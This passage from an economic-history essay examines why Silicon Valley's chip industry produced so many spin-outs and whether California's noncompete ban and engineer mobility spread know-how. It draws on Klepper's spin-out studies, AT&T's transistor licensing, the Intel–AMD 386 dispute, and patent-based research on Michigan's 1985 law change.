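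In a second test, based on sales, 20 of the 85 Valley entrants reached the top 20 at some point, compared with 15 of the 538 elsewhere. Among firms that started out with monolithic circuits, being in the Valley multiplied the odds of reaching the top 20 by about five. Controlling for parentage reduced that figure to about 2.4. Because so few firms reached the top 20, this estimate is statistically compatible with both no effect and a large one.

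Even if parentage fully explains how well the spin-outs did, it is unclear what the parents passed on. Klepper allows that people may have learned how to run a chip company at Fairchild, or that Fairchild may have hired better people. Only the first would be a transfer of know-how. Noyce and Moore would probably have built a good company after working almost anywhere, so Intel's success is weak evidence of what they learned at Fairchild.

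### Spin-outs that parentage can't explain

The theory also fails a test of its prediction that equally good firms produce spin-outs at the same rate everywhere. Klepper compared 96 of the larger firms year by year, allowing for market share, age and recent acquisitions, and counting only spin-outs that reached the consultancy's lists. Each extra percentage point of market share raised the odds of a spin-out by about 27 percent, as he expected. But a Valley firm was about five times as likely to produce one in a given year as a similar firm elsewhere. With Fairchild excluded, it was 2.3 times as likely, and the evidence for any difference was weaker.

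Even a factor of 2.3 would matter a great deal over time. If firms in one region have 2.3 times as many spin-outs as firms elsewhere, and those spin-outs in turn have 2.3 times as many of their own, the region's second generation will be more than five times as large.

Klepper lists several possible reasons for the number of spin-outs in the Valley without choosing between them. Venture capital was easier to get there, specialized suppliers let founders start small, and people who saw former colleagues succeed may have decided to try it themselves. California's treatment of noncompetes is another possible reason. A weaker version of Gilson's argument is therefore still possible, in which the law increased the number of spin-outs without making any of them better.

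Employers in the Valley could still try to keep people from leaving. By one account that Klepper cites, Intel's founders had seen what departures did to Fairchild and decided to threaten departing employees with trade secret suits, whether or not any secrets were involved. Intel had six spin-outs by 1986 anyway, all large enough to appear on the lists.

### Texas Instruments and Dallas

The consultancy's lists show three spin-outs from Texas Instruments and 14 from Fairchild. This is the hardest case for a theory based on good parents, because Texas Instruments was as much a pioneer as Fairchild and consistently had the larger market share. By Klepper's reasoning, Dallas should have had at least as many spin-outs as the Valley.

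Dallas produced only three spin-outs, but two of them reached the top 20. Mostek, a Texas Instruments spin-out that started near its parent in 1969, had two listed spin-outs of its own, and both also reached the top 20. One of these was the memory maker Micron, which started and raised its money in Boise, Idaho. In total, four of the five firms reached the top 20, compared with seven of Fairchild's 14. So good parents had good spin-outs in Dallas too, but few people there left to start firms.

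Klepper mentions California's law and a more entrepreneurial culture at Fairchild as possible reasons. A comparison of two companies can't separate these reasons. Texas Instruments and Fairchild operated under different state laws, but they also had different owners, and the owners matter in Klepper's later explanation.

### Olds and Detroit

The car industry formed a similar cluster around Detroit. None of the 69 firms that entered between 1895 and 1900 was near the city. Olds Motor Works, a successful engine maker in nearby Lansing, began making cars in 1901 and had 26 percent of the market by 1905. It produced seven spin-outs in eight years. Olds also bought all its parts from local businesses, and two of these suppliers later helped Cadillac and Ford succeed, so know-how spread through supply contracts as well as departing employees.

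By 1924, 112 firms had started making cars in the Detroit area, and 48 percent of them were spin-outs, compared with 15 percent elsewhere. Klepper found that leading firms had the most spin-outs in both cars and chips. The table gives his spin-out rates per 100 years of production by each kind of firm. For chips, the rates count only spin-outs on the consultancy's lists.

| Parent firms | Silicon Valley | Chip firms elsewhere | Detroit area | Car firms elsewhere |
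|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading firms | 9.4 | 3.1 | 15.8 | 5.3 |
| Other firms | 3.3 | 0 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| All firms | 6.8 | 1.7 | 9.2 | 2.4 |

Detroit allows a better test of the theory than Silicon Valley does. Nearly all the traced Valley firms were spin-outs, so there were few other firms to compare them with, whereas more than half of Detroit's car makers were not spin-outs. Klepper found that Detroit firms had a 32 percent lower annual exit rate than car makers elsewhere. Once he separated out the spin-outs, the other Detroit firms did no better than their counterparts elsewhere. The best survivors were nine spin-outs that came from leading car makers and started with at least $300,000 in capital. Their exit rate was 87 percent lower than that of other spin-outs. Klepper measured these firms' size when they entered, so this result, unlike his semiconductor test, doesn't depend on later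 success.

Detroit also had no equivalent of Stanford, and its biggest firms became giants that made many of their own parts. Klepper concludes that a cluster built on spin-outs doesn't need the features that writers usually credit for Silicon Valley's rise.

The ban on noncompetes doesn't belong on that list, because Michigan had one too. The Michigan Supreme Court (1922) quoted a 1905 statute that voided agreements not to enter any employment or business, "whether reasonable or unreasonable." Miller Canfield's *Commercial Non Compete Agreements Easier to Enforce*, a law firm's summary of Michigan's rules, names the sale of a business as the main exception. Before 1905, according to the summary, the state's courts enforced noncompetes after balancing the interests of the two parties and the public. The ban lasted until the 1980s.

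Of the 14 leading spin-outs that Klepper traces to Detroit-area firms, three began before the ban (Ford in 1903, and Reo and Maxwell-Briscoe in 1904) and eleven after it. So Detroit's first important departures didn't require a ban, but most of its growth took place under one. Both regions had unusually high rates of spin-outs and, for most of the relevant years, similar laws. Detroit is therefore good evidence against a special role for Stanford or venture capital, but almost no evidence against Gilson.

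### Leaving because the boss said no

A model in which spin-outs inherit their parents' abilities does not explain why employees leave to start their own firms, and it makes the Valley's growth puzzling. Fairchild never had more than 13 percent of the semiconductor market, but in 1980 it and four of its spin-outs together had 39 percent. If the spin-outs had only copied their parents, they should mostly have taken their parents' customers.

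Klepper and Thompson's explanation of spin-outs, in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2009), starts from three older theories. In the first, employees make a discovery and keep it from their employer because they don't expect a fair reward. In the second, the employer knows about the idea but has less use for it than a new firm would, perhaps because it would undercut existing products. In the third, employees learn the business and then start their own firms. None of these theories gives much weight to honest disagreement about which ideas are good.

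In Klepper and Thompson's theory, people who think alike found a firm, and each gets different evidence about what it should do next. They discuss the evidence, and their views move closer together. But some managers are poor judges of other people's ideas and give those ideas too little weight.

Suppose an engineer thinks a new circuit would bring in $10 million and the manager thinks $2 million. Developing it inside the firm would cost $4 million, so the manager refuses. Starting a new company to make it would cost $6 million. The engineer will leave if they can find an investor who shares the higher estimate. If the manager had valued the circuit at $5 million, the firm would have developed it more cheaply than a new company could, and the engineer would not have needed to leave.

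This explanation fits several patterns that other theories handle less well. Semiconductor firms had more spin-outs after they hired a chief executive from outside or a company from another industry bought them. These new managers are likely to be bad at judging a chip engineer's proposals. Spin-outs also peaked when the parent was about 15 years old. The founders of a young firm presumably still agree with one another, and those of an old firm may have settled their main disagreements.

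Klepper traced the origins of 13 leading Valley spin-outs and attributed 12 to disputes over technology, management or stock options. Cypress, for example, spun out of AMD in 1982 to use CMOS, a low-power type of circuit that AMD and other established firms did not want. VLSI Technology spun out of Synertek in 1979 after the computer maker Honeywell bought Synertek and installed its own managers. The exception is Zilog, whose founders left Intel in 1974 because of personal tensions.

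There were similar quarrels in Detroit's car industry. Ransom Olds had given up control of his company to raise money from Samuel Smith, a businessman with little experience of manufacturing. Olds clashed with Smith and Smith's son over whether to make larger cars and how to reduce defects, and they forced him out in 1904. Two years later, his former sales manager and chief engineer also left, after the Smiths dropped the pair's new car at the last minute.

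Klepper thinks this may be what separated Fairchild from Texas Instruments. Fairchild's semiconductor business, like Olds Motor Works, answered to people who did not understand it. Texas Instruments, by contrast, was already an electronics company before it made transistors. If that is right, some of Silicon Valley's spin-outs exist because Fairchild had a badly managed parent company on Long Island. An employer that listens to its engineers might then keep most of them, whether or not noncompetes are enforceable.

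This evidence is skewed, however, because Klepper's list contains only successful spin-outs. The ideas on it are ones the employer was wrong to refuse, and any bad proposals that Fairchild turned down would be missing from it. Some of the accounts also come from the founders, who had reason to remember their old bosses as shortsighted.

*Disagreements, employee spinoffs and the choice of technology* (Thompson and Chen, 2011) models employees who leave to continue with an old technology that their employer is giving up, rather than to pursue a new idea. Fairchild began this way, with the silicon transistor that Shockley had dropped.

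Some of these departures may have moved a technical lead to another firm without shortening it, because when a firm closes after its best people take its know-how elsewhere, the number of firms with that know-how stays the same. Philco left the industry within two years of losing the founders of Electronic Arrays, a spin-out of its General Microelectronics subsidiary. Honeywell sold Synertek seven years after buying it.

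When Fairchild's first spin-outs, Amelco and Signetics, succeeded with integrated circuits, Fairchild realized it had misjudged the market. It responded by developing its own circuits and captured 30 percent of integrated-circuit sales. It did not need to hire anyone back. Its engineers already knew how to make the circuits, but management had not been convinced that they would sell.

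## Licensing, second sources and suppliers: know-how shared on purpose

Saxenian, Gilson and Klepper mostly study know-how that left a company with its people, often against the company's wishes. But semiconductor companies also shared know-how on purpose. Langlois and Steinmueller put much more weight on this deliberate sharing in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, which builds on earlier studies by the economists John Tilton and Richard Levin. They note that few industries have spread their core technology so widely so early, and attribute this to AT&T's decision to license the transistor to almost anyone. On this view, rivals could have kept up with one another fairly well even if engineers had rarely changed jobs.

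### AT&T teaches its competitors

In September 1951 Bell Labs invited military researchers and their contractors to learn about the transistor. In April 1952 it held a nine-day symposium for more than 100 people from almost 40 companies. Over 30 companies then bought licenses for $25,000 each, which AT&T credited against later royalties. At the original royalty of 5 percent of the selling price, that payment covered the royalties on a company's first $500,000 of transistor sales. AT&T cut the rate to 2 percent in 1953.

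AT&T had both legal and commercial reasons to license generously. The government had sued in 1949 to break up the company, and AT&T's managers did not want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices. Its engineers also expected to learn from other companies' improvements. Jack Morton of Bell Labs compared licensing to casting bread on the water and said that "sometimes it comes back angel food cake." AT&T needed transistors for its telephone network, so it benefited from better and cheaper ones no matter who made them.

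Visitors learned different things at the two meetings, according to *The Nature, Sources, and Consequences of Firm Differences in the Early History* (Holbrook, Cohen and colleagues, 2000). The 1951 meeting covered how transistors worked, how to design them and what to make them from, all of which Bell Labs could put in writing. In 1952 the visitors also learned how AT&T's factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania, made transistors, including informal techniques that depended on tacit knowledge. But a better design by Shockley was already replacing the early type of transistor made there, so many of the techniques soon became obsolete.

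### Who used the transistor patents

*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) measures the effect of the licenses by counting how often later patents cited Bell's transistor patents as work they built on. It compares 72 of these patents with other companies' patents from the same year and field that had received the same number of citations before 1952. From 1953 on, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 135 percent relative to the comparison group.

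Companies that had sent people to the symposia increased their citations by about 600 percent, and other companies by about 100 percent. Teaching in person may well have helped, but the companies that attended were probably also the keenest to use transistors. Because few companies attended, those that had not still accounted for two-thirds of the total increase.

The result most relevant to the argument about job-hopping is that the whole increase in citations came from inventors with no patenting connection to Bell. Several researchers, including Shockley, quit Bell Labs in the 1950s, and such people could have been behind the new inventions. Nagler and colleagues therefore separated out inventors who had ever patented for Bell, along with their co-inventors and those people's co-inventors, and found that this group's citations did not rise.

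Citations are a limited measure, though, because they show that someone built on an idea but not that anyone could make transistors in quantity. If a former Bell engineer taught a new employer's staff to run a furnace, these data would include no trace of it unless the engineer was named on a patent. Nagler and colleagues also can't tell whether licensing produced extra inventions or brought forward ones that would have come anyway. This matters less for the length of technical leads, because a rival that catches up sooner shortens the lead either way.

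### The 1956 decree and the integrated circuit patents

The government's lawsuit ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T stayed intact but had to license all its existing patents royalty-free and its later ones at reasonable rates. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) found that the decree led to a lasting increase in inventions that built on Bell's patents, but only outside telecommunications. In an earlier version of the paper (2017), they estimated the increase at 17 percent and attributed it mainly to young and small companies.

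Citations to the transistor patents did not rise further when the royalties fell to zero. Companies had been able to buy access since 1952, and the price seems to have deterred few of them. IBM, RCA and General Electric had access even earlier because they already exchanged patent rights with AT&T under cross-licensing agreements. Their citations to the transistor patents rose much less after 1952 than other companies' did.

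Fairchild and Texas Instruments repeated AT&T's policy with the integrated circuit. After years of fighting over whose patents covered it, the two companies cross-licensed their patents in 1966, and each then offered licenses to anyone for 2 to 4 percent of profits on the circuits. By then Fairchild's first spin-outs had been making integrated circuits for several years, so the agreement probably did more to protect companies from lawsuits than to teach them how to make the circuits.

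### Buyers who wanted more than one supplier

Military demand helped new companies catch up because the armed services bought from whoever could deliver. Government agencies bought 36 to 39 percent of the industry's output from 1955 to 1958, and almost half in 1959 and 1960. In 1959, AT&T's manufacturing arm and eight established makers of vacuum tubes, the devices that transistors replaced, received 78 percent of the government's research money, but newer companies made 69 percent of the sales to the military. These orders paid for production experience, so the newer companies could build tacit know-how without hiring people from a competitor.

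Large buyers, such as computer makers, also wanted a second source, meaning another manufacturer able to supply the same part. Competition between the two suppliers kept prices down, and trouble at one factory would not stop deliveries. A company with a promising new chip might therefore have to help a competitor make it before customers would design it into their products.

### Intel, AMD and the 386

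Intel was in this position around 1980. It had a new microprocessor, the 8086, and hoped computer makers would adopt its design as the standard. It asked AMD to be the second source. AMD had held a license to some of Intel's patents and copyrights since 1976, but it was planning to enter the market with Zilog and would have to drop that plan to accept Intel's offer. The fullest account of what followed is the Supreme Court of California's decision in *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994), which relies on the findings of an arbitrator who heard evidence on 355 days.

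Intel and AMD signed a ten-year agreement in February 1982. Either company could offer the other a new chip. If the other accepted, the developer handed over the licenses and technical information needed to make the chip. In return, the developer received royalties and earned the right to make one of the other company's chips. The rate of exchange came from a formula based on the chips' size and complexity. Intel also had to supply masks, the stencils that carry a chip's pattern, for some parts. In 1984 the companies agreed that AMD would make the next two processors in the family, the 80186 and 80286, for substantial royalties. The deal left out circuitry that engineers used for testing and development.

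AMD thus received a finished design, but it still had to make the chip in its own factory. It could do so because it had been making chips since its founders left Fairchild in 1969. The written material was useful partly because people who had come to AMD from other companies already knew how to use it.

In mid-1984 Intel secretly decided to be the only maker of its next processor, the 80386 (or 386). It would accept no more chips from AMD, so AMD could never earn the right to make the 386 in exchange. Intel hid the decision because it feared that a chip with only one maker would sell less well, and it didn't want AMD to team up with the Japanese companies Hitachi or NEC. An Intel manager noted in 1985 that there was no hurry to find a second source since "everyone assumes AMD will be one."

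The 386 became available in July 1986. AMD had to take it apart, study it and design an equivalent, and its version did not reach the market until March 1991, four years and eight months later. For part of that time the 386 was the leading processor for IBM-type personal computers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Revokes AMD Rights to 386 Technology* (1993), so the delay cost AMD a great deal.

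AMD was partly to blame. The arbitrator found that AMD knew by mid-1985 that Intel would not accept the chips AMD was offering, and that AMD should have either gone to arbitration then or started copying the 386 as soon as it could buy one. Tech Monitor reported that AMD had asked for $2.27 billion and received $15.3 million for masks that Intel had failed to deliver. The arbitrator also gave AMD a permanent, royalty-free license to any Intel technology in its version of the 386. An appeals court struck down the license in 1993, but the Supreme Court of California restored it the next year.

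This case suggests that job-hopping alone did not keep leads short. AMD could sell the same processors as Intel while Intel shared its designs. When Intel stopped, AMD took almost five years to match the 386, even though the companies were neighbors and California law left Intel's engineers free to join AMD. The obstacle may have been partly legal, since an engineer who brought the 386's layout to AMD would have exposed the company to a trade secret suit. But the delay also suggests a limit on what mobility can do, because engineers can take their skills to a new employer much more easily than a particular design with hundreds of thousands of parts.

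### Selling the same furnace to everyone

Chip companies built their own equipment at first because nobody would sell it to them. Julius Blank, one of Fairchild's founders, asked several manufacturers to make furnaces, and each told him the market was too small. Pillai, in *The Emergence of Tools Suppliers in the Semiconductor Industry*, used interviews with people from the early industry to study how independent suppliers got started. Chip companies often taught these suppliers, knowing that the suppliers would sell the resulting equipment to competitors.

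Texas Instruments designed a furnace with a spare set of temperature sensors that took over if the first set burned out. Thermco built it, and a former employee recalled that Texas Instruments didn't mind if other customers bought the same feature. Kulicke and Soffa, a small machine shop in Philadelphia, made special tools for AT&T's plant in Allentown. Companies that had bought transistor licenses saw these tools when they visited Allentown, then stopped in Philadelphia on the way home and ordered their own.

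When Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce started Intel, they decided to leave equipment making to outside suppliers. Moore said they accepted that suppliers might pass Intel's improvements on to the rest of the industry, because a supplier with many customers made better equipment than a chip company could make for itself.

That can be a good bargain. Suppose a better furnace costs $5 million to develop and is worth $1 million to each of ten chip companies. None of them would pay to develop it alone, but a supplier that sells it to all ten can charge each an extra $700,000 and more than cover the cost. Each chip company is then $300,000 better off, although none has gained an advantage over the others.

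Equipment also reduced the tacit know-how a newcomer needed. An engineer who had learned from ruined batches that a sensor could fail was less valuable once the furnace had a spare sensor. Some suppliers were also started by former employees of chipmakers. Art Lasch had been Moore's technician at Fairchild and helped build its furnaces before selling an improved version through his own company, Electroglas. Fairchild encouraged him and became a customer, so this was one departure the employer wanted. But people who tell the story decades later may remember their old companies as more generous than they were.

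### Favors between engineers

The engineers Saxenian heard about, who phoned friends at other companies for help, were often taking part in a kind of trade. In 1987 Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, described the same practice among American steel mills and called it informal know-how trading. An engineer helps a competitor's engineer with a problem and expects help in return. No manager signs a contract, and engineers soon stop helping someone who doesn't return the help.

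Von Hippel's reasoning also explains which secrets engineers will trade. Suppose two companies each know one trick worth $100,000 a year to any company that uses it. Each also earns an extra amount, x, from its own trick while the other company lacks it. Trading gives each company $200,000 a year, compared with $100,000 + x if they don't trade, so trading pays only when x is less than $100,000.

For a fix to a common furnace fault, x is small, because the competitor would soon find the fix anyway. For a process that makes a chip nobody else can make, x may be millions. We would therefore expect engineers to trade routine fixes and keep quiet about whatever gives their company its lead. The example one executive gave Saxenian fits this, since it was an old fix. Informal trading probably helped weaker companies reach the industry's normal standard without doing much to shorten the leader's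 advantage.

### The same documents, different results

The channels differed in how much tacit know-how they carried.

| Channel | What the recipient got in writing or hardware | Tacit know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Patent licenses, cross-licenses and the 1956 decree | Permission to use an invention and a description of it | None |
| Bell Labs symposia | Theory, designs and materials | Some factory technique in 1952, much of it soon obsolete |
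| Intel's agreement with AMD | Chip designs, masks and the right to copy them | Probably little, since AMD already made chips |
| Equipment suppliers | Machines that included earlier customers' improvements | Built into the machine, so the buyer needed less |
| Informal advice | Little | Cures for particular problems |

Japan acquired its semiconductor know-how mainly through licenses. Its government barred American companies from setting up there, so they could only export to Japan or sell their technology to Japanese companies. Probably few American engineers went to work for those companies. Yet Japan exported more semiconductors than it imported from 1956 to 1968, largely because it made cheap germanium transistors for radios. It did less well as silicon replaced germanium. Its transistor imports grew by 45 percent a year from 1961 and overtook exports in 1968. A lack of know-how is only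 one possible reason, since Japanese companies had specialized in radios, which didn't need silicon.

Buying licenses and machines also didn't give a company the production skills that Fairchild's engineers had learned from failed batches. Manuals and suppliers' catalogs were unlikely to include what a leading company had learned in the previous few months yet. The quickest way to get this know-how was to hire someone who had done the work.

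Texas Instruments hired Gordon Teal from Bell Labs, and at Texas Instruments he perfected the silicon transistor ahead of competitors, many of which had access to the same patents. Hiring him helped create a technical lead, whereas under the precedent argument, the movement of people between firms should shorten leads.

The main objection to the licensing view is that companies with the same documents had very different results. Holbrook and colleagues studied four companies, three of which had people at the Bell Labs symposia. One of those three failed quickly, another eventually left the industry, and only Motorola was still prospering in 2000. Fairchild, the fourth company, had sent nobody and was at first the most successful. The vacuum tube makers also had transistor licenses, large laboratories and most of the government's research money. By 1975, RCA was the only big electronics company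 among them still in the industry's top ten.

These results suggest that the people using the documents mattered a great deal, but they don't show that those people had to come from a competitor. A company could hire someone like Teal or train its own staff over several years with the help of military orders. Differences in management and choice of product could also explain why some companies with licenses failed. Licensing probably explains how so many companies could enter the industry. To find out how much job-hopping added, researchers need evidence on who moved and what their new employers could do afterward.

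## Did noncompete law raise mobility, and did mobility spread know-how?

Economists have looked for evidence mainly in patents. An American patent names its inventors and usually the company that owns it, so someone who appears on two patents with different owners has probably changed jobs. Citations between patents also give a rough indication of who learned from whom.

Researchers have to check both whether people change jobs more often where employers can't enforce noncompetes and whether people who change jobs bring know-how their new employers would otherwise lack. Either claim can be true without the other. Engineers might move for better pay, for example, and bring nothing their new colleagues don't already know.

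### Job changes in California's computer firms

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), compared how often people changed employers in 20 large metropolitan areas. They used a monthly government survey of households, which includes moves that don't appear in patents. Computer industry workers in California changed jobs within their region more often than those in other states. These workers were not employed by chip makers, though, and the data come from long after the Fairchild departures.

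Marx and Fleming point out in their review, *Non-compete Agreements*, that the difference appeared only in the computer industry. California's ban covers every industry, so the law can't have been enough to make people move. Fallick and colleagues suggested that computer workers gain more from moving because companies in their industry build products from standard parts, which makes skills learned at one company useful at another. That is plausible, but they acknowledged that they had no direct evidence about noncompetes and that local culture could also explain the result.

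Hyde, who argues against noncompetes in an article for the Cato Institute, reports that a man in California's computer industry was 56 percent more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian. This figure has the same problem in a worse form, because both live under the same law and the comparison therefore doesn't measure the law's effect.

### Michigan's accidental change of law

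A better test would be a state that changed its law for unrelated reasons, and Michigan came close. Its 1905 ban on noncompetes, which had covered Detroit's early car makers, ended on March 27, 1985, when the legislature repealed it as part of a general antitrust reform. For *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (2008), Marx, Strumsky and Fleming read more than twenty pages of legislative analysis of the reform and found no mention of noncompetes. A Michigan lawyer also told them that the change was unintended.

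They identified 98,468 inventors who had patented before the law changed, in Michigan or in ten other states that they classed as not enforcing noncompetes. They followed these inventors' patents through 2006 and compared the change in mobility in Michigan with the change in the other states. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all the states equally.

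Michigan's raw mobility rate rose from 7.18 percent before the change to 8.98 percent after it. In the other states, the rate rose by 36 percent, from 7.95 to 10.80 percent. If Michigan's rate had also grown by 36 percent, it would have reached about 9.75 percent. The actual rate was roughly 8 percent lower than that.

The estimated drop for inventors outside the car industry was 19.8 percent in the January 2008 draft and 8.1 percent in the version published in 2009. This difference shows that the estimate depends heavily on how researchers build the model, and the lower number is safer to use.

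The drop was larger for inventors who specialized in a narrow technology. Noncompetes usually bar people from working for listed competitors or in a particular field. A general programmer can find a job elsewhere, but most companies that want a speech-recognition scientist compete with that scientist's old employer. A chip engineer who knew how to run diffusion furnaces was probably in a similar position, so the average drop may understate how much noncompetes would have reduced mobility in semiconductors.

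The estimated effect of the law is larger after allowing for the car industry, whose troubles at the time are the obvious alternative explanation. This is because inventors at Michigan car companies became more mobile relative to others.

The critics who question the Route 128 story have also examined these statistics, and they argue that eight of the ten comparison states did enforce reasonable noncompetes. That would invalidate a simple comparison of strict and lenient states, but it matters less here because the comparison states mainly need to have kept their law roughly the same while Michigan changed its own.

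Their point about small numbers is more serious. They estimate that the law prevented 100 to 200 moves a year within Michigan, but they seem to have counted the moves in all eleven states as Michigan's. By the draft's count, Michigan's inventors made 3,307 recorded moves in the whole period. An 8 percent drop therefore means fewer than 300 missing moves over about twenty years, or at most about 14 a year. With so few missing moves, modest errors in matching names across patents could matter.

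The critics' best objection is that mobility fell too soon after the law changed. The 1985 act kept the old ban in force for contracts already signed, and Michigan courts refused to enforce those contracts, so noncompetes should have begun to bind people gradually, as they signed new contracts. Instead, the drop in mobility was strongest in the first several years and then weakened.

One possible answer is that people obeyed contracts no court would have enforced. Marx later interviewed 52 patent holders in speech recognition and found that some had left the field because of a noncompete even though nobody had sued them. Michigan lawyers were publicizing the change in the law within months, and engineers may not have known that their old contracts were still void. But there is no direct evidence that Michigan's inventors thought this way in 1986.

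Other work on Michigan supports the same conclusion. Marx and Fleming report that inventors became more likely to leave for states that did not enforce noncompetes, even excluding moves to California. The effect disappeared when they pretended that Ohio or Pennsylvania had changed its law instead. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) adds that technical workers in Michigan became more likely to switch industries after 1985, and that those who did earned less. This is what we would expect if noncompetes kept people out of the work they knew best.

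The Michigan evidence makes it likely that enforcing noncompetes reduces mobility, but the 8 percent effect is much smaller than the eightfold gap between Silicon Valley and Route 128 in the count Gilson cites. Gilson could reply that a ban shapes a region's habits over decades and that repealing the ban doesn't undo them quickly. He may be right, but then the Michigan study can't confirm the part of his theory that would explain most of the gap.

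### A randomized experiment with recruiters

Another weakness of the state-law studies is that they rarely show who had signed a noncompete. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) avoided this in *Clause and Effect* by assigning the contracts. They worked with two finance firms that made about 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters, and randomly varied whether an offer included a noncompete, how long the noncompete lasted and how prominent it was.

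Removing the noncompete increased moves between the two competing employers by 36 to 52 percent. Many workers seemed unaware that they had signed a noncompete until the firm contacted them after the job ended. *The Economics of Noncompete Clauses* (Starr 2026), a review of the research, also finds that noncompetes affect behavior even where they are unenforceable, so California's law may have freed people less than its text suggests.

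Cowgill and colleagues' study is the strongest evidence that noncompetes hold people back, although it covered freelance recruiters on short contracts, whose work is very different from that of chip engineers. Removing noncompetes greatly increased mobility but led to no detectable leaks of company secrets, and the study had enough data to rule out even small effects. However, all the workers had signed nondisclosure agreements, and a recruiter probably knows few valuable secrets. Measuring leaks also misses tacit skill, which an engineer can use to improve a competitor's factory without revealing a secret.

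### Most of the extra moves were to new firms

The study of mobility closest to the Fairchild story is *Spinoffs and the mobility of U.S. merchant semiconductor inventors* (Cheyre, Klepper and Veloso, 2015). Merchant firms sell their chips to other companies. The three economists used patents to track inventors who changed employers and combined this with data on the origins of the larger chip makers. They found that inventors moved more often in Silicon Valley, largely because so many spin-outs started there. Most of the extra moves were from established firms to recent entrants.

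Spin-outs partly explain this, because a new chip company needs experienced people and can get them only from existing chip companies. A region where firms produce several times as many spin-outs will have more job changes even if its engineers are no more inclined to move than engineers elsewhere.

Spin-outs raised mobility in the Valley even before the industry had clustered there. Cheyre and colleagues also argue that spin-outs raise mobility without a ban on noncompetes, although they accept that a ban may lead to more spin-outs. So the law may have raised mobility mainly by helping people start companies, which then hired workers from other firms. As in Klepper's earlier work, Cheyre and colleagues' data on companies' origins leave out most small spin-outs.

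Some evidence suggests that stricter noncompete law reduces the number of new firms. Stuart and Sorenson (2003) found that after biotechnology firms went public or were bought, which gave employees money to leave, more biotechnology start-ups followed in states that did not enforce noncompetes. Critics showed that they had misclassified most of the states they counted as lenient. Sorenson then reran the analysis with only California and North Dakota as lenient and got similar or stronger results. But the effects were largest in California, which differs from other states in many ways besides its law.

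*Born Different* (Baslandze and Vardishvili, 2025) finds that strict noncompete law is also associated with fewer spin-outs across patenting industries. Klepper left open why equally good firms produced more spin-outs in Silicon Valley than elsewhere, and these results make the law a more plausible explanation than it was when he wrote.

If most of the additional movement was into new firms, it probably did more to create competitors than to keep the existing leaders level with one another. Someone who left Intel for a start-up brought Intel's know-how to the start-up, but National did not gain that know-how until it hired someone from one of those two companies.

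### Following engineers through patent citations

Researchers have mostly counted citations to test whether know-how moved with people. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) did this for semiconductor patents. If know-how stays near its source, inventors should cite patents from their own region more than chance would predict. This pattern appeared only in regions where engineers often changed employers but seldom moved away. According to Hyde, Silicon Valley was the only region in the 1990s where patents frequently cited other companies' work, while engineers at IBM and Texas Instruments mostly cited their own company's.

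This supports Saxenian's description of the Valley but is weak evidence that job changes were the cause. The Valley also had more chip companies working on related problems, and its engineers read the same papers and used the same suppliers. Because the Valley stands out so clearly from other regions, almost anything distinctive about it will correlate with the citations.

Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer*, tracked individual engineers instead. They searched semiconductor patents for inventors who had first patented in the United States and later in South Korea or Taiwan. After removing false matches, they had 28 engineers, who filed 72 patents before moving and 82 afterward.

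They then paired each patent that these engineers cited in their new jobs with one from the same technology and period that the engineers had not cited. Suppose 10 percent of the cited patents came from the engineer's old employer, but only 2 percent of the matched ones did. Because the field and date are the same, the difference suggests that the engineer was building on work from the old job. Song and colleagues found that the cited patents came from the engineers' former firms more often than the matched patents did.

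This result is especially useful because the engineers had moved overseas, so sharing suppliers, local meetings or lunch spots with their old colleagues can't explain the citations. Some were hired in Korea and Taiwan, which received no American semiconductor patents in 1983. In 1997 Korea received 386 and Taiwan 267, compared with Germany's 155. Song and colleagues' interviews in both countries suggested that engineers with American experience played a significant part in this growth.

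But the citations can't show how large a part hiring these engineers played. The search found only twenty-eight people, too few to have built two national industries, although it must have missed many who never patented. Korean and Taiwanese firms also learned through subsidiaries in the United States. Engineers cite work they already know, and they could have continued their old research in Seoul without teaching their colleagues anything. To measure the effect on the new employer, we would need to compare it with similar firms that tried to hire such engineers and failed.

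Song and colleagues stress that a new employer must already know enough to use what its hires tell it. A firm with no production experience may not understand an expert's advice. AMD could work from Intel's designs because it already knew enough to use them. On this view, hiring from the leader helps a close rival more than a distant one, so mobility would shorten small leads the most.

Know-how may also travel back to the company that lost the engineer. Hyde describes research in which firms become more likely to cite another company's patents after losing employees to it. He takes this to mean that losing an employee gives a firm access to a new network. That fits Saxenian's stories of engineers phoning old colleagues, but firms might also cite those patents because they watch a competitor more closely once it has hired their people.

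### Stricter noncompete law and fewer patents

Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei (2023), in *Innovation, Inventor Mobility, and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements*, tested both claims together, with far more data than the Michigan study. They scored how easily employers could enforce noncompetes in every state and the District of Columbia for each year from 1991 to 2014, then compared patenting before and after each state's first change in law. Most of the changes came from precedent-setting court decisions.

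The average move toward stricter enforcement of noncompetes cut a state's patents, weighted by later citations, by 16 to 18 percent. The effect grew over time and lasted at least ten years. High-quality patents fell by at least as much as the rest, so the loss was not limited to trivial inventions.

Inventors also changed jobs less, and the declines in mobility and patenting were almost perfectly correlated across technologies. This is strong evidence that lower mobility caused the fall in patenting, but the correlation may partly reflect how moves are measured. Patent records show a move only when the inventor patents again, so a fall in patenting can by itself reduce the number of moves that researchers see.

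Johnson and colleagues' second piece of evidence avoids this problem. They separated patents that cited at least one other American firm from those that cited only the company's own work or sources such as universities and foreign firms. Stricter law reduced the first group twice as much as the second. We would expect this difference if people who change jobs bring ideas with them, but there would be no obvious reason for it if noncompetes hurt invention only by discouraging employees.

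They also checked whether inventors had just taken their work to other states. They compared national patenting in technologies that had most of their inventors in states that later became stricter with national patenting in other technologies. The first group fell behind, which would not be expected if invention had merely crossed state lines. They estimate that if every state tightened its law by the average amount, patenting in a typical technology would fall by 23 percent nationwide.

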